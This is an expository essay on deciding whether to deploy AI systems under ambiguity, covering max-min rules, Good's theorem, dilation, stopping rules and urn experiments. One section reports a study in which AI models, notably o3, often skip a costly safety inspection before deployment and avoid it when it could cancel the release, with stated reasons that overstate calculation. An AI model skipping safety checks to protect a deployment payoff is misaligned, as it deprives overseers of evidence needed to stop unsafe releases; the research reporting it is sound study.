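A frequentist, who treats the observed frequency as the probability, is indifferent between A and B, since either is worth 0 per job with full deployment and 0.30 with limits. A max-min developer wouldn't fully deploy either, because both worst cases are below 0. They would release B with limits, where it is worth at least 0.26 per job, but would hold A back because it could lose 0.08 per job even with limits. B's 450 extra runs change the max-min developer's decision even though the observed failure rate is the same.

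This is an example of a preference for precision, which means preferring the option with more relevant observations when two options have the same observed frequencies. The frequencies have to match because otherwise the option with more observations could be worse.

### Ranking actions together with their evidence

Eichberger and Guerdjikova's 2008 model turns a data set into a set of probabilities but has no decision rule, although they mention max-min as a natural candidate. Their 2013 paper, *Ambiguity, data and preferences for information*, adds a decision rule. In most theories of choice, a person ranks actions while the evidence stays fixed. In the 2013 model, a person ranks pairs of an action and a data set. A developer can therefore compare "deploy B, knowing that it failed 10 times in 500 runs" with "deploy A, knowing that it failed once in 50". The developer can also compare deploying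 the *same* system based on either record. That second comparison is hypothetical, since nobody can choose what their data show, but it isolates the effect of the evidence on how attractive an action is.

Eichberger and Guerdjikova use such rankings to derive the α-max-min rule, applied to the set of probabilities that the person forms from the data. (In some of their papers, α is the weight on the best case instead of the worst.) The working-paper version, *Ambiguity, Data and Preferences for Information* (Guerdjikova and Eichberger, 2012), separates the objective parts of a person's beliefs (the number of observations and their frequencies) from the subjective parts (the similarity of past cases to the present one and the amount of ambiguity that the person perceives).

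Two developers with the same 50 runs can therefore disagree because one finds the runs less relevant, considers a wider range of failure rates possible, or puts more weight on the worst end of the same range. Frick and colleagues showed that choices based on a single body of evidence don't always reveal which of the last two reasons applies. Rankings across data sets provide more information for distinguishing them.

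If the person perceives no ambiguity, the set shrinks to a single probability, and the model reduces to the similarity-weighted frequency of Billot and colleagues. If all the runs are also equally relevant, the person is indifferent between A and B.

### Few observations and unlike observations

The 2013 model also separates the two sources of ambiguity in the 2008 model: having few observations and having observations from dissimilar cases. This distinction matters when a developer compares systems, because a long test record often comes from cheap tests that only loosely resemble real use.

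Suppose all 500 of B's runs took place in a simplified environment, and the developer thinks B's failure rate in real use could be anywhere from half to three times its rate there. B's range widens to between 1.0% and 7.2%, and in the worst case, full deployment loses 2.59 per job. With a million runs in the simplified environment, still with 2% failures, the worst-case loss would fall to 2.00. If those million runs had taken place under real conditions, the loss would be practically zero. So 0.59 of the original loss comes from having only 500 runs, and the other 2.00 comes from testing in a simplified environment.

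With limits, B's worst case after a million simplified runs is a loss of 0.10 per job, compared with 0.08 for A after only 50 realistic runs. A max-min developer who had to release one of them would choose A. A developer therefore can't rank two systems by the number of test runs alone. This is consistent with a preference for precision, which counts only relevant observations.

A long record can also have gaps. In the preliminary draft *Data, Cases and States*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2024) consider what a person should expect from an action that nobody has tried under the conditions at hand. In their approach, the person fills the gap with a set of frequencies from the most relevant cases, which might be outcomes of the same action under other conditions or of other actions under the same conditions. The person then applies the α-max-min rule to each kind of condition separately and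 weights the results by how often each kind occurs.

To see how this affects the comparison, suppose one real job in five involves a payment. A had no failures in 40 ordinary runs and one failure in 10 payment runs, while all of B's 500 runs were ordinary. The overall frequencies are still 2% for both. For B's payment jobs, the developer can borrow B's own rate on ordinary jobs, 2%, or A's rate on payment jobs, 10%. Full deployment of A is then worth

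0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 50 × 0.10) = 0,

while full deployment of B is worth between −0.8 and 0. A developer with any α above 0 now prefers A, the system with a tenth as many runs.

The example also shows a weakness of the draft. For most of it, Eichberger and Guerdjikova assume that people trust an observed frequency however few observations it comes from, so one failure in 10 payment runs counts as a failure rate of exactly 10%. They say their 2013 methods could account for the uncertainty of small samples. They also reserve a weight γ for conditions that don't appear in the data. One application in the draft is choosing between machine-learning algorithms that sort objects into classes. An algorithm usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so Eichberger and Guerdjikova put both success rates into the set instead of using only the higher one.

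### Inferring the attitude from two bets

A developer who prefers B to A on the original records doesn't necessarily dislike ambiguity. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate is 3.8% for A and 2.2% for B, so an ordinary Bayesian would also prefer B.

A bet in the opposite direction separates the two motives, as it does with Ellsberg's urns. Suppose the developer can also place the earlier side bet on serious failures, and chooses which system to bet on. The Bayesian places it on A, where it is worth 0.92 per job, compared with 0.10 on B. A max-min developer places it on B, where the worst case is a loss of 0.004, compared with 0.04 on A. A developer who chooses B both times dislikes ambiguity, and one who chooses A both times likes it. As Bricet describes it, the 2013 model predicts that ambiguity-averse people prefer the more precise data set whichever outcome they bet on.

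When failures are rare, however, this test may detect only the strongest aversion. The imprecise Dirichlet ranges for A and B extend much further above 2% than below it, so the developer chooses B for both bets only if their α is above 0.98. Anyone with an α between 0.02 and 0.98 deploys B and places the side bet on A, as the Bayesian does. The test is far more sensitive when the observed frequency is 50%. For 5 blue balls in 10 draws and 50 in 100, the ranges are 42% to 58% and 49% to 51%, and anyone with an α above 0.5 prefers the longer record for bets on either colour. A company that wants to measure its reviewers' attitudes should therefore use even odds rather than its own failure data.

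### What people choose in experiments

Bricet tested this prediction in the first of two experiments from 2018, which compared bags with records of 100 and 10 draws. The 91 participants made choices at five different shares of blue. To break ties without offering "indifferent" as an answer, Bricet made the frequencies differ by one ball. At the 50% level, for instance, the long record showed 51 blue balls in one pair of bags and 49 in the other, while the short record always showed 5 in 10. Each participant made four choices at each level, two for bets on blue and two for bets on red. Someone who always followed the observed frequency would choose whichever bag's record showed their colour slightly more often. Bricet classed a participant as ambiguity-averse at a given level if they chose the long record at least three times out of four in a consistent pattern. Participants were paid for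 one randomly selected choice, drawing a ball from the actual bag to win €18 or €6, including a fee for taking part.

| Approximate share of blue | Followed the observed frequency | Other Bayesian patterns | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-loving | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 28% | 29% | 25% | 6% | 12% |
| 50% | 42% | 12% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
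| 70% | 27% | 33% | 17% | 5% | 18% |
| 90% | 33% | 23% | 21% | 9% | 14% |
| All | 33% | 25% | 20% | 9% | 13% |

Aversion was no more common at 50% than at 10%, although it should have been easiest to see at 50% if participants had thought in terms of imprecise Dirichlet ranges. This suggests that they reasoned in a simpler way.

Bricet also scored each person from −10, for always choosing the short record, to +10, for always choosing the long one. The average was 0.96, small but significantly above zero. Three people scored 10, and nobody scored below −4. Few people therefore had a strong, steady preference for precision, and almost nobody steadily preferred imprecision. She supports the idea that ten draws already feel like enough by citing an earlier experiment by Ert and Trautmann, in which people who could sample as often as they liked, at no cost, typically stopped after 11 to 15 draws.

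The second experiment in Bricet's (2018) *Preferences for information precision under ambiguity* compared an urn of known composition with one that participants knew only from past draws. Bricet varied the number of draws but kept the frequencies constant. Most participants chose the known urn for bets on both colours, as in Ellsberg's original problem, but they didn't value the two urns significantly differently. She also found no evidence that a longer record made the ambiguous urn more valuable to them, though this doesn't show that length has no effect. A company that asks its reviewers to choose between two systems may see a preference for precision that disappears when it asks them how much each system is worth.

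A later urn experiment in the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* did find a clear effect of sample size, using much shorter records. Each of 98 business-school students considered 11 covered urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One urn came with no information, and the others with a sample of at most 12 draws. For each urn and colour, the researchers looked for an urn of known composition that the student considered equally good to bet on. Suppose a student treats a bet on either colour from a covered urn as equivalent to a 45% chance of winning. The chances for red and black then add up to 90%, and the missing 10% measures the student's aversion to ambiguity.

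The researchers measured each urn's ambiguity as the variance that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would still assign to the proportion of red balls after seeing the sample. Average aversion to ambiguity rose with this variance (p < 0.001), as did the individual aversion of 73 of the 98 students. Forty students liked ambiguity when there was little of it and disliked it when there was more. The average switching point was a variance of 0.018, which lies between the variances for a sample of 2 red and 6 black balls and a sample of 2 red and 7 black. A student who switched at that point could therefore go from disliking the ambiguity to liking it after one more draw.

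The results are hard to apply to A and B. With at most 12 draws, the variance can't fall below 0.0044, so part of the students' apparent liking for very low ambiguity comes from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The variance for A is only 0.0007, so both records are more precise than anything in that experiment. Bricet's comparison of 10 draws with 100, however, has the same tenfold difference as 50 runs against 500. Together, the two studies are consistent with the idea that people care a lot about the first ten observations and much less about later ones.

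*The price for instrumentally valuable information* (Bricet, 2018) reviews several other experiments and finds mixed results. Baillon and colleagues found that information moved people closer to expected utility, but not all the way. Nicholls and colleagues found that learning from samples didn't reduce violations of the sure-thing principle. In Ert and Trautmann's study, sampling reversed the usual pattern, so that people avoided ambiguity when the frequency of winning was low and sought it when it was high.

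### From what people do to what a developer should do

Like Ellsberg's urns, these experiments show how people bet but don't settle whether a developer ought to prefer B. With limited deployment, a frequentist sees no difference between the two systems. A developer with a uniform prior and no aversion to ambiguity values B at 0.17 more per job than A, while a max-min developer, who compares the worst cases, values it at 0.34 more. Much of the case for B can therefore rest on an ordinary estimate rather than a taste for avoiding ambiguity, and a critic can challenge that estimate by questioning the prior. The rest of the case requires a defence of max-min.

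The best argument for B, which doesn't depend on α, is that limited deployment is better than holding it back at every failure rate in its range. This isn't true of A, so releasing B with limits comes closer to what Gilboa calls objectively rational. But that doesn't show A is more dangerous, since A's failure rate could well be lower.

Always favouring the longer record would also do harm across many decisions, because new systems always start with short records. Bricet cites a 2012 paper by Eichberger and Guerdjikova about farmers who can adopt a new technology in response to climate change. When there is little information about the new method and too many farmers are ambiguity-averse, most farmers stay with the traditional one, and innovation is inefficiently slow. The farmers who try the new method produce the data that could persuade the others. Similarly, a developer who never releases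 a less-tested system, even to a few users, misses the evidence those users would have provided.

### Known results and tests not yet run

The 2013 model ranks data sets whose contents the person already knows, so a developer who prefers B's record to A's can't conclude from that preference alone that A needs another 450 runs. The developer already knows about B's ten failures when comparing the two systems, but must decide how many more runs of A to pay for without knowing how they will turn out.

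To match B's record, A would have to fail exactly 9 times in its next 450 runs. Even if A's true failure rate were exactly 2%, the chance of that would be only about 13%. A developer who starts from a uniform prior and has seen A's first 50 runs should put the chance at about 4%, because A's true failure rate is still uncertain. Many other results are possible, and they would lead to different decisions.

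| Failures in A's next 450 runs | Full record | Range for p | Best option at every p in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 in 500 | 0.6% to 1.0% | Deploy fully |
| 9 | 10 in 500 | 2.0% to 2.4% | Deploy with limits |
| 29 | 30 in 500 | 6.0% to 6.4% | Hold |

All three records have the same number of observations, so a preference for precision doesn't distinguish between them. But they support different choices, which is what matters to the developer.

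Bricet makes the same distinction. She explains that in the 2013 model, people who are more averse to ambiguity put a higher value on a precise data set, but only when the frequencies are held constant. New information changes both how much ambiguity people perceive and what they expect to happen. Her paper proposes an experiment on this second case, in which participants put a value on a bet before seeing any new draws. The bets involve three bags of 100 balls. The first holds 50 balls of each colour, the second has a composition chosen at random by the experimenter with known odds, and the third has a composition whose odds participants aren't told. For the second and third bags, participants consider samples of five different sizes and must say in advance how they would bet after each possible result. This is much closer to the position of a developer deciding whether to pay for tests.

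A developer may prefer a system that has been tested more without wanting to run more tests, or the reverse. A max-min developer may much prefer a record of 10 failures in 500 runs to one of 1 in 50, but has no reason to order more runs if no result would change the decision. A frequentist is indifferent between those two records but may still want 450 more runs of A, the system with only 50, because they could show that its failure rate is well below or well above 2%.

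## Deciding whether to test more first

A developer who could run more tests has to decide whether they are worth the money and the delay. A theorem from 1967 shows that free tests can't make the decision worse on average for a developer who maximises expected value. This result doesn't always hold under the max-min rule, so a developer who follows that rule may have reason to refuse some free evidence.

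### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved the result in a three-page note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything known about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second. Good replied that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with more evidence.

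For the developer, the proof goes as follows.

1. Before the tests, the developer works out the expected value of each option and picks the best, say deploying.
2. Each possible test result would change the value of deploying. For a Bayesian, the present value is exactly the average of these later values, weighted by the probability of each result.
3. After any result the developer can still deploy, so the best option at that point is worth at least as much as deploying.
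4. Averaged over all the results, choosing after the tests is therefore worth at least as much as deploying now.

In symbols, with e for a possible result and a for an option,

Σ P(e) × max V(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × V(a given e) = max V(a),

where each maximum is over the options and each sum is over the results. The two sides are equal, and the test is worth nothing, only when one option is best after every possible result.

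Torsell shows that several people had the idea before Good, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Leonard Savage in his 1954 book. In 1931, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets. Good wrote that his proof also covers evidence a person already has, because consulting a record is an observation. A developer should therefore read the old incident logs before paying for new runs.

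Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that a test has no effect beyond the information it provides. This assumption fails if a court could later use each recorded failure against the company. The proof also assumes that the developer knows how the results were selected, which is a problem if the team chooses which tests to report.

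### What 50 more runs are worth

With a uniform prior and 50 clean runs, deploying is worth 0.04 per job. Suppose the developer can do 50 more runs before deciding.

| Serious failures in 50 further runs | Probability | Estimated p | Value of deploying, per job | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.51 | Deploy |
| 1 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.02 | Deploy |
| 2 or more | 24% | 3.8% on average | −0.92 on average | Hold |

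Holding is worth 0, so the decision after the tests is worth 0.505 × 0.51 + 0.252 × 0.02, or about 0.26 per job. The value of information is 0.26 − 0.04 = 0.22 per job, before subtracting the cost of the tests. All of this value comes from the last row, where the tests prevent a release that would lose 0.92 per job.

In a release of 1,000 jobs, the 50 runs are worth as much as 224 good jobs, so the developer could spend up to the value of about 4.5 good jobs on each run. The system also does no jobs while the developer waits. If the delay is the only drawback, the developer should still do the runs unless waiting would lose more than 85% of the release's jobs.

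That conclusion is much weaker if the developer can deploy with limits, which is already worth 0.31 per job. The same 50 runs raise the value per job to only 0.37, a gain of 0.06, and a delay that lost more than 16% of the jobs would cancel it. The value of the runs also depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior and only full deployment or holding available, they are worth about 0.07. Tests are generally worth most when the choice is close, as it is with the uniform prior.

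### The same runs under the max-min rule

A max-min developer using the imprecise Dirichlet set (s = 2) holds after 50 clean runs. If the next 50 runs are also clean, the highest estimate of p drops from 2/52 to 2/102, and deploying is worth at least 0.02 per job. If any of them fails, the developer still holds.

The developer values these runs in advance using the prior in the set that makes them least valuable. This is the most pessimistic prior, in which both imaginary runs are failures. Under it, the probability that 50 more runs are all clean is only 25%, and a clean result brings a gain of 0.02 per job, so the tests are worth 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 per job. A developer with the uniform prior thinks a clean result is twice as likely and gains 26 times as much per job if it happens.

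| Further runs after the first 50 | Value to an expected-value developer | Value to a max-min developer |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 450 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Enough to reveal p exactly | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The first two rows show why a small batch has little value under max-min. Even if 48 further runs are all clean, the highest estimate is exactly 2%, the break-even point, so no result would give the developer a reason to deploy. A larger batch is worth more per run because it can bring the highest estimate well below that point.

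After 100 clean runs, the two developers swap places.

| Clean runs so far | Value of the next 50 to an expected-value developer | Value of the next 50 to a max-min developer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 200 | Less than 0.001 | 0.001 |

By then the expected-value developer is fairly sure that deploying is right, while the max-min developer has just crossed the break-even point and still has much more to learn. The max-min developer therefore values testing less than the expected-value developer at first, and more later. The difference also depends on which options the developer has. If the developer can deploy with limits after the first 50 runs, the next 50 are worth 0.06 under expected value and 0.04 under max-min.

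These figures are for a set of priors. If the set instead contained fixed values of p up to 3.85%, Manski's objection to max-min would apply, and the developer would hold the system back without testing it, because a bad system can always pass by luck.

In the calculation with priors, the most pessimistic prior gives the lowest expected value both before and after the tests. The max-min developer therefore acts like a Bayesian with that prior, so Good's theorem still holds. The theorem can fail when the worst prior depends on the test result.

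### A free check that a developer would refuse

Suppose the developer knows that a certain kind of job has a 1% chance of serious failure, so deploying the system on it is worth 0.5. A second model can check each job in advance, at no cost, and label it safe or unsafe. The check has the same error rate for safe and unsafe jobs, but that rate is unknown and could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

If the check is wrong with probability 90%, Bayes' rule gives a job labelled safe a failure probability of

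(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8.3%.

| Error rate of the check | Failure probability after "safe" | Failure probability after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.11% |

Prior-by-prior updating turns a known 1% probability into a range from 0.11% to 8.3%, whichever label the job gets. This effect, called dilation, makes the worst case for deploying a loss of 3.17, so a max-min developer who would have deployed without the check holds after either label. Anyone who foresees this will refuse the check, and would even give up as much as 0.5 per job to avoid it.

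No single error rate would make both labels lower the value of deploying. But the developer's worst case changes with the label. After "safe", it is that the check is nearly always wrong, and after "unsafe", it is that the check is nearly always right. The second step of Good's proof therefore fails, because the lowest value of deploying is 0.5 before the check and −3.17 after either label, and 0.5 is not an average of those later values.

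Less cautious developers can have the same problem. Under the α-max-min rule, either label lowers the score for deploying if α is above 0.11, and the developer switches to holding if α is above 0.23. But this happens only if the range of possible error rates is wide. If the developer knew the check was wrong between 40% and 60% of the time, the highest failure probability after either label would be 1.5%, and even a max-min developer would deploy. The decision changes only if the error rate could be as high as about 67%, which is far worse than chance but conceivable if the first model has learned to fool the second.

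Philosophers have known about this conflict for some time. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked when someone would pay not to receive free information. One of their cases was max-min with a set of probabilities. In *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), Bradley and Steele describe the puzzle as a clash between two attractive claims: that it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence before a decision, and that a rational person may have imprecise beliefs. They show that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules available.

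The problem also arises under rules other than max-min. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) uses a rule that averages over unknown outcomes and then adjusts for the person's attitude to ambiguity. In its main example, a person wins a prize of 1 for guessing which of two urns is the true one, and can first see a ball drawn from the true urn. Of the 20 balls, 4 have an unknown colour. Seeing the draw raises the value of the guess from 0.5 to about 0.6 for an ambiguity-averse person who values a wholly unknown chance of the prize at 0.25. When the paper adds 10 balls whose colours and urns are both unknown, the value of the draw can become negative. With a neutral attitude to the uncertainty about the draw itself, the paper's formulas make it negative for anyone who values a wholly unknown chance at less than about 0.22, so a small change in attitude is enough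 to make useful evidence unwelcome.

### Ways to keep the evidence

The developer can commit to a plan before seeing the label. "Deploy whatever the check shows" is worth 0.5 at every error rate, while "deploy only after 'safe'" is worth between −0.34 and 0.84. A max-min developer would choose the first plan, and the check would do no harm. Carrying out such a plan is called dynamic consistency. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's updating rule ensures dynamic consistency by making later choices follow the plan that was best at the start. But the developer must still consider what would have happened under the other label, and must deploy on a job labelled unsafe even though it might have an 8.3% chance of failing.

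Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed instead to restrict the set of probabilities. Their condition, called rectangularity, requires the set to contain every combination of the possible beliefs about the label with the possible beliefs after each label. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) explain that the set then contains one worst-case belief that guides the choices at every stage. In the example, rectangularity widens the initial range for the failure probability to between 0.11% and 8.3%. The developer would hold from the start, so the check could no longer reverse the decision. But this makes the choices consistent by discarding the one thing the developer knew for certain, that the job fails with probability 1%.

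Bradley and Steele prefer to change the decision rule. They favour rules that only permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to. In the example, Bewley's rule only permits it. The rule ranks deploying above holding before the check and leaves them unranked after either label, so a developer who treats the original plan as the status quo may carry it out. The developer isn't forced to reverse the plan, but the rule gives no guidance on whether to look at the label.

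*Preferences for Partial Information and Ambiguity* (Li, 2015) offers a fourth way to resolve the conflict. Theories usually assume that people are dynamically consistent, that they ignore what can no longer happen, that they may have any attitude to ambiguity, and that they don't mind how uncertainty is revealed. Li drops the last assumption and allows for people who dislike partial information. In this model, a max-min person is never better off for learning part of the truth before the final outcome if the information can't affect a decision. Complete information is always welcome when there is a decision to make. The model also helps explain why ambiguity can persist, since people who avoid the information that would reduce it may never learn enough to eliminate it.

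A developer's best remedy is usually to test the check on runs with known outcomes. If its error rate turned out to be between 10% and 30%, a job labelled safe would have at most a 0.43% chance of failure, and one labelled unsafe would have at least a 2.3% chance. Deploying only on jobs labelled safe would then be worth at least 0.55 per job, compared with 0.5 without the check, so even a max-min developer would want to use it.

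### When to stop testing

So far the developer has chosen one batch of tests at a time. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald studied the more general problem of how long to collect evidence before taking an action that can't be reversed. A Bayesian continues until the next piece of evidence is worth less than the time and money needed to collect it.

Auster and colleagues add ambiguity to Wald's problem, with a decision maker who uses the max-min rule and prior-by-prior updating. In their model, ambiguity changes behaviour only if each action has its own bad state. If the same state is worse for every action, the decision maker behaves just like a Bayesian with the most pessimistic prior. This is true of the running example, because holding is worth 0 whatever p is. That changes if holding back a good system is itself a loss.

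Suppose a developer is looking for decisive proof that a system is sound while a rival prepares to release one with the same design.

| | System is sound | System is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −40 |
| Drop | 0 | 2 |

Dropping a sound system is worse than dropping an unsound one, because the rival will win the customers. Each week of searching costs about 0.35 and, if the system is sound, has a 50% chance of finding the proof. If the system is unsound, no proof exists. With these figures, a Bayesian gives up when the probability that the system is sound falls to 5%.

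The developer starts with a set of probabilities, from 20% to 50%, that the system is sound. Each week without a proof halves the odds that it is, so the lowest probability falls to 5% after 2.2 weeks and the highest after 4.2. At the start, the developer's worst case is a long and useless search, which is most likely if the probability is 20%, so the best plan is to give up after 2.2 weeks.

When that moment comes, the set runs from 5% to 17%, and the developer now mainly fears dropping a sound system. The worst case is 17%, which justifies another two weeks of searching. The developer abandons the plan and continues well past the point where stopping had seemed sensible. Auster and colleagues compare this with a theorist who can't let go of an unproved theorem.

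A developer who foresees the change of mind but can't commit will try to prevent it by stopping early. In the model, the developer stops at random, because mixing stopping and searching hedges against both mistakes. With the figures above, the developer searches for about 1.9 weeks and then gives up at a random moment, on average two and a half days later. In 59% of the cases where no proof turns up before then, even the lowest probability in the set is still above 5% when the developer gives up, so a Bayesian with any belief in the set would keep searching. The same attitude to ambiguity can therefore make a developer stop too early or search too long.

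Greater ambiguity strengthens both tendencies and spreads out the stopping times. The main pattern still holds when evidence arrives gradually, which is closer to AI testing than a single proof is. But the result is theoretical, and no experiment in the paper tests it. It also assumes that people predict their own future choices perfectly.

Other assumptions give other stopping rules. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) uses preferences that don't produce such reversals. In its model, a person samples more as ambiguity grows, up to a cutoff. Beyond the cutoff, the best choice is to take the option with known odds without sampling. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) finds that the time inconsistency returns under the α-max-min rule, so it no longer makes sense to look for a single best stopping time. The paper instead looks for a policy that the person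 would have no reason to abandon later.

A company can avoid much of this by writing down a stopping rule before testing begins and giving someone outside the test team the authority to enforce it. The rule could be "run 50 more tests, then deploy if there is at most one failure", which is the best plan for the expected-value developer who can only deploy fully or hold. The developer should be free to change the plan if it learns something the plan didn't foresee, such as a new kind of failure, because the commitment was meant to prevent changes of mind about results it had already considered.

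### Whether people refuse ambiguous evidence

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people behave as dilation predicts. They asked 91 Princeton students to value a $20 bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. The students then saw a message stating the ball's colour. A chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true, so the message's reliability was ambiguous in the same way as the free check's.

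Suppose the probability that the message is true could be anywhere between 20% and 80%. Under prior-by-prior updating, any message then widens the chance of winning from exactly 50% to between 20% and 80%. Ambiguity-averse students should therefore value the bet less after any message and should pay to avoid seeing one.

Most did neither. Of the 89 students in the main analysis, 35 were averse to ambiguity, judging by how they valued a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. After the message, 57% of these 35 gave the same value for the bet as before, and 31% gave a lower one. When the experimenters offered a choice between seeing the message and not seeing it, with different prizes attached, 51% put no value on seeing it, and 37% put a negative value on it, meaning they wanted to avoid it.

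The 17 students who liked ambiguity reacted more strongly. Most (59%) valued the bet more after the message, and the median change across the group was an increase of $1. This fits the theory, but most of them also put no value on seeing the message, which does not fit it. The group is small, and Shishkin and Ortoleva advise caution because a random error in one answer could affect both how a student was classified and the measured change.

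Shishkin and Ortoleva offer two explanations. The students may follow a different updating rule, such as Hanany and Klibanoff's, under which an ambiguity-averse person wouldn't react to the message. Or they may update prior by prior but ignore messages that would make them worse off. In either case, a developer wouldn't have to refuse the free check, because it could look at the label and still deploy.

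The evidence is mixed, though. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment by Kops and Pasichnichenko in which most ambiguity-averse participants put a negative value on information. People may also find it hard to use evidence of uncertain quality even when they want it. In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2019) told participants the colour of a ball drawn from a second urn, made by adding equal numbers of red and black balls to the first. The researchers didn't say how many balls they had added, so a red ball could be strong or weak evidence that the first urn was mostly red. These participants departed from Bayes' rule significantly more than participants who knew how accurate the signal was.

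A clean run is also hard to interpret when the developer doesn't know how realistic the test environment is. In one of Epstein and Halevy's numerical examples, drawing a red ball raises the probability of red from 50% to 82% if nobody has added any balls, but only to 53% if 45 extra of each colour have been added. A developer who can't tell which of two such figures applies would do better to find out how realistic the tests are than to run more of them.

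### Whether AI models ask for safety evidence

As developers give AI agents more of their work, an agent may decide whether to look at a safety report. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, a model could deploy a system immediately or first inspect evidence about its safety. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and halting earned 0. The 900 scenarios varied in the probability and severity of a problem, the penalty for inspecting, and how the evidence was available. Each model went through every scenario five times.

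| Model | Inspected the evidence | When a problem had a 10% probability | When it had a 70% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% | 53% |

In scenarios that offered the model a named safety report, severity had a much larger effect on the inspection rate than probability did. The rate for o3 rose from 15% when the possible problem was negligible to 89% when it was severe.

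The probability of a problem had only a weak effect on whether the models inspected, which is hard to reconcile with the value of information. Suppose every problem causes a failure after launch, and a model that finds one halts. Inspection then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so it is worth 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that maximised expected points would not give up 30 points to inspect in the first case, but would give up 60 points, the largest numerical deduction, in the second. Yet the sevenfold increase in value raised the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity complicates the comparison, because a negligible problem need not cause a failure. Still, the models' explanations made their behaviour look more calculated than it was, with an automated classifier labelling 92% to 100% of their reasons for inspecting as expected-value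 reasoning.

In a separate test of 50 selected scenarios, all four models inspected every time when inspection was free and created no obligations, as Good's theorem recommends. When inspection deducted 60 points, the rates dropped to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. When inspection was free but could lead to delay or cancellation, o3 inspected 40% of the time. Its rate rose to 86% when the obligation to fix problems remained but cancellation was no longer possible. The possible loss of the deployment payoff affected o3 much more than the duty to fix problems, so its behavior looks more like a response to the hidden downside of inspecting than an attempt to avoid information.

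A model that inspected more often wasn't always more cautious afterwards. Opus 4.8 halted in 53% of the cases it inspected and o3 in 71%, although all four models halted in at least 88% of the cases that required it. A developer who tests only how an agent responds to a known problem would therefore miss the cases in which the agent doesn't inspect.

The scenarios told each model that evidence existed and what it would cost, so they can't show whether an agent would notice by itself that evidence was missing. The most severe problem also differed in kind, because it involved discrimination against a protected group. Tafveez warns that the classifier's rules favoured the expected-value label, and that the models may tend to avoid information even if they don't say so. Even so, the effect of cost was large enough to suggest that a developer who lets an agent prepare a release should make the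 safety check free and compulsory, so that the release doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of what the check is worth.

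## When preferring the better-tested option misleads

Choosing the system with more test runs is a sound habit when two systems have the same observed failure frequency and the developer knows nothing else about them. Real comparisons rarely meet both conditions, and the habit can then lead to five errors. (They come on top of problems from earlier sections: runs that share a prompt count for less than they seem to, dilation can make a developer refuse a free check, and holding may itself be the more ambiguous option.)

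### A longer record with worse results

Suppose system C had no serious failures in 50 runs, while system D had 9 in 500, or 1.8%. With s = 2, the imprecise Dirichlet range for the failure rate is 0 to 3.85% for C and 1.79% to 2.19% for D. A max-min developer compares only the upper ends of these ranges, so it prefers D. With limits, D is worth at least 0.28 per job and C at least 0.12.

Yet C has the better results, and ordinary estimates favour it, if only slightly. With a uniform prior, the estimated failure rate is 1.92% for C and 1.99% for D. These averages understate C's advantage, because a small chance of a very high failure rate raises its average. The probability that C fails less often than D is 62%. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimates are 0.98% for C and 1.90% for D, and full deployment is worth 0.51 per job for C but only 0.05 for D.

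Choosing D loses little here because the averages are so close. The loss grows if D's record gets worse, because the max-min developer keeps preferring D until it has failed 18 times in 500. With 17 failures, D's upper value is 3.78%, still just below C's. Under the uniform prior, D's estimated failure rate is then 3.6%, nearly double C's, and the probability that C is safer is 83%. Choosing D with limits over C with limits then loses an average of 0.17 per job.

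People make the same choice in the laboratory. All the answers that Bricet classed as ambiguity-averse included at least one bet on a longer record with a slightly lower share of the winning colour, such as 49 blue balls in 100 draws rather than 5 in 10. About half included two such bets. They gave up very little, since one percentage point of a €12 difference in winnings is worth 12 cents.

A developer can notice this error by asking how many failures the better-tested option would need before they chose the other one. If it would take 18 failures, when the less-tested option has none, the developer is choosing almost entirely by the amount of testing rather than the results.

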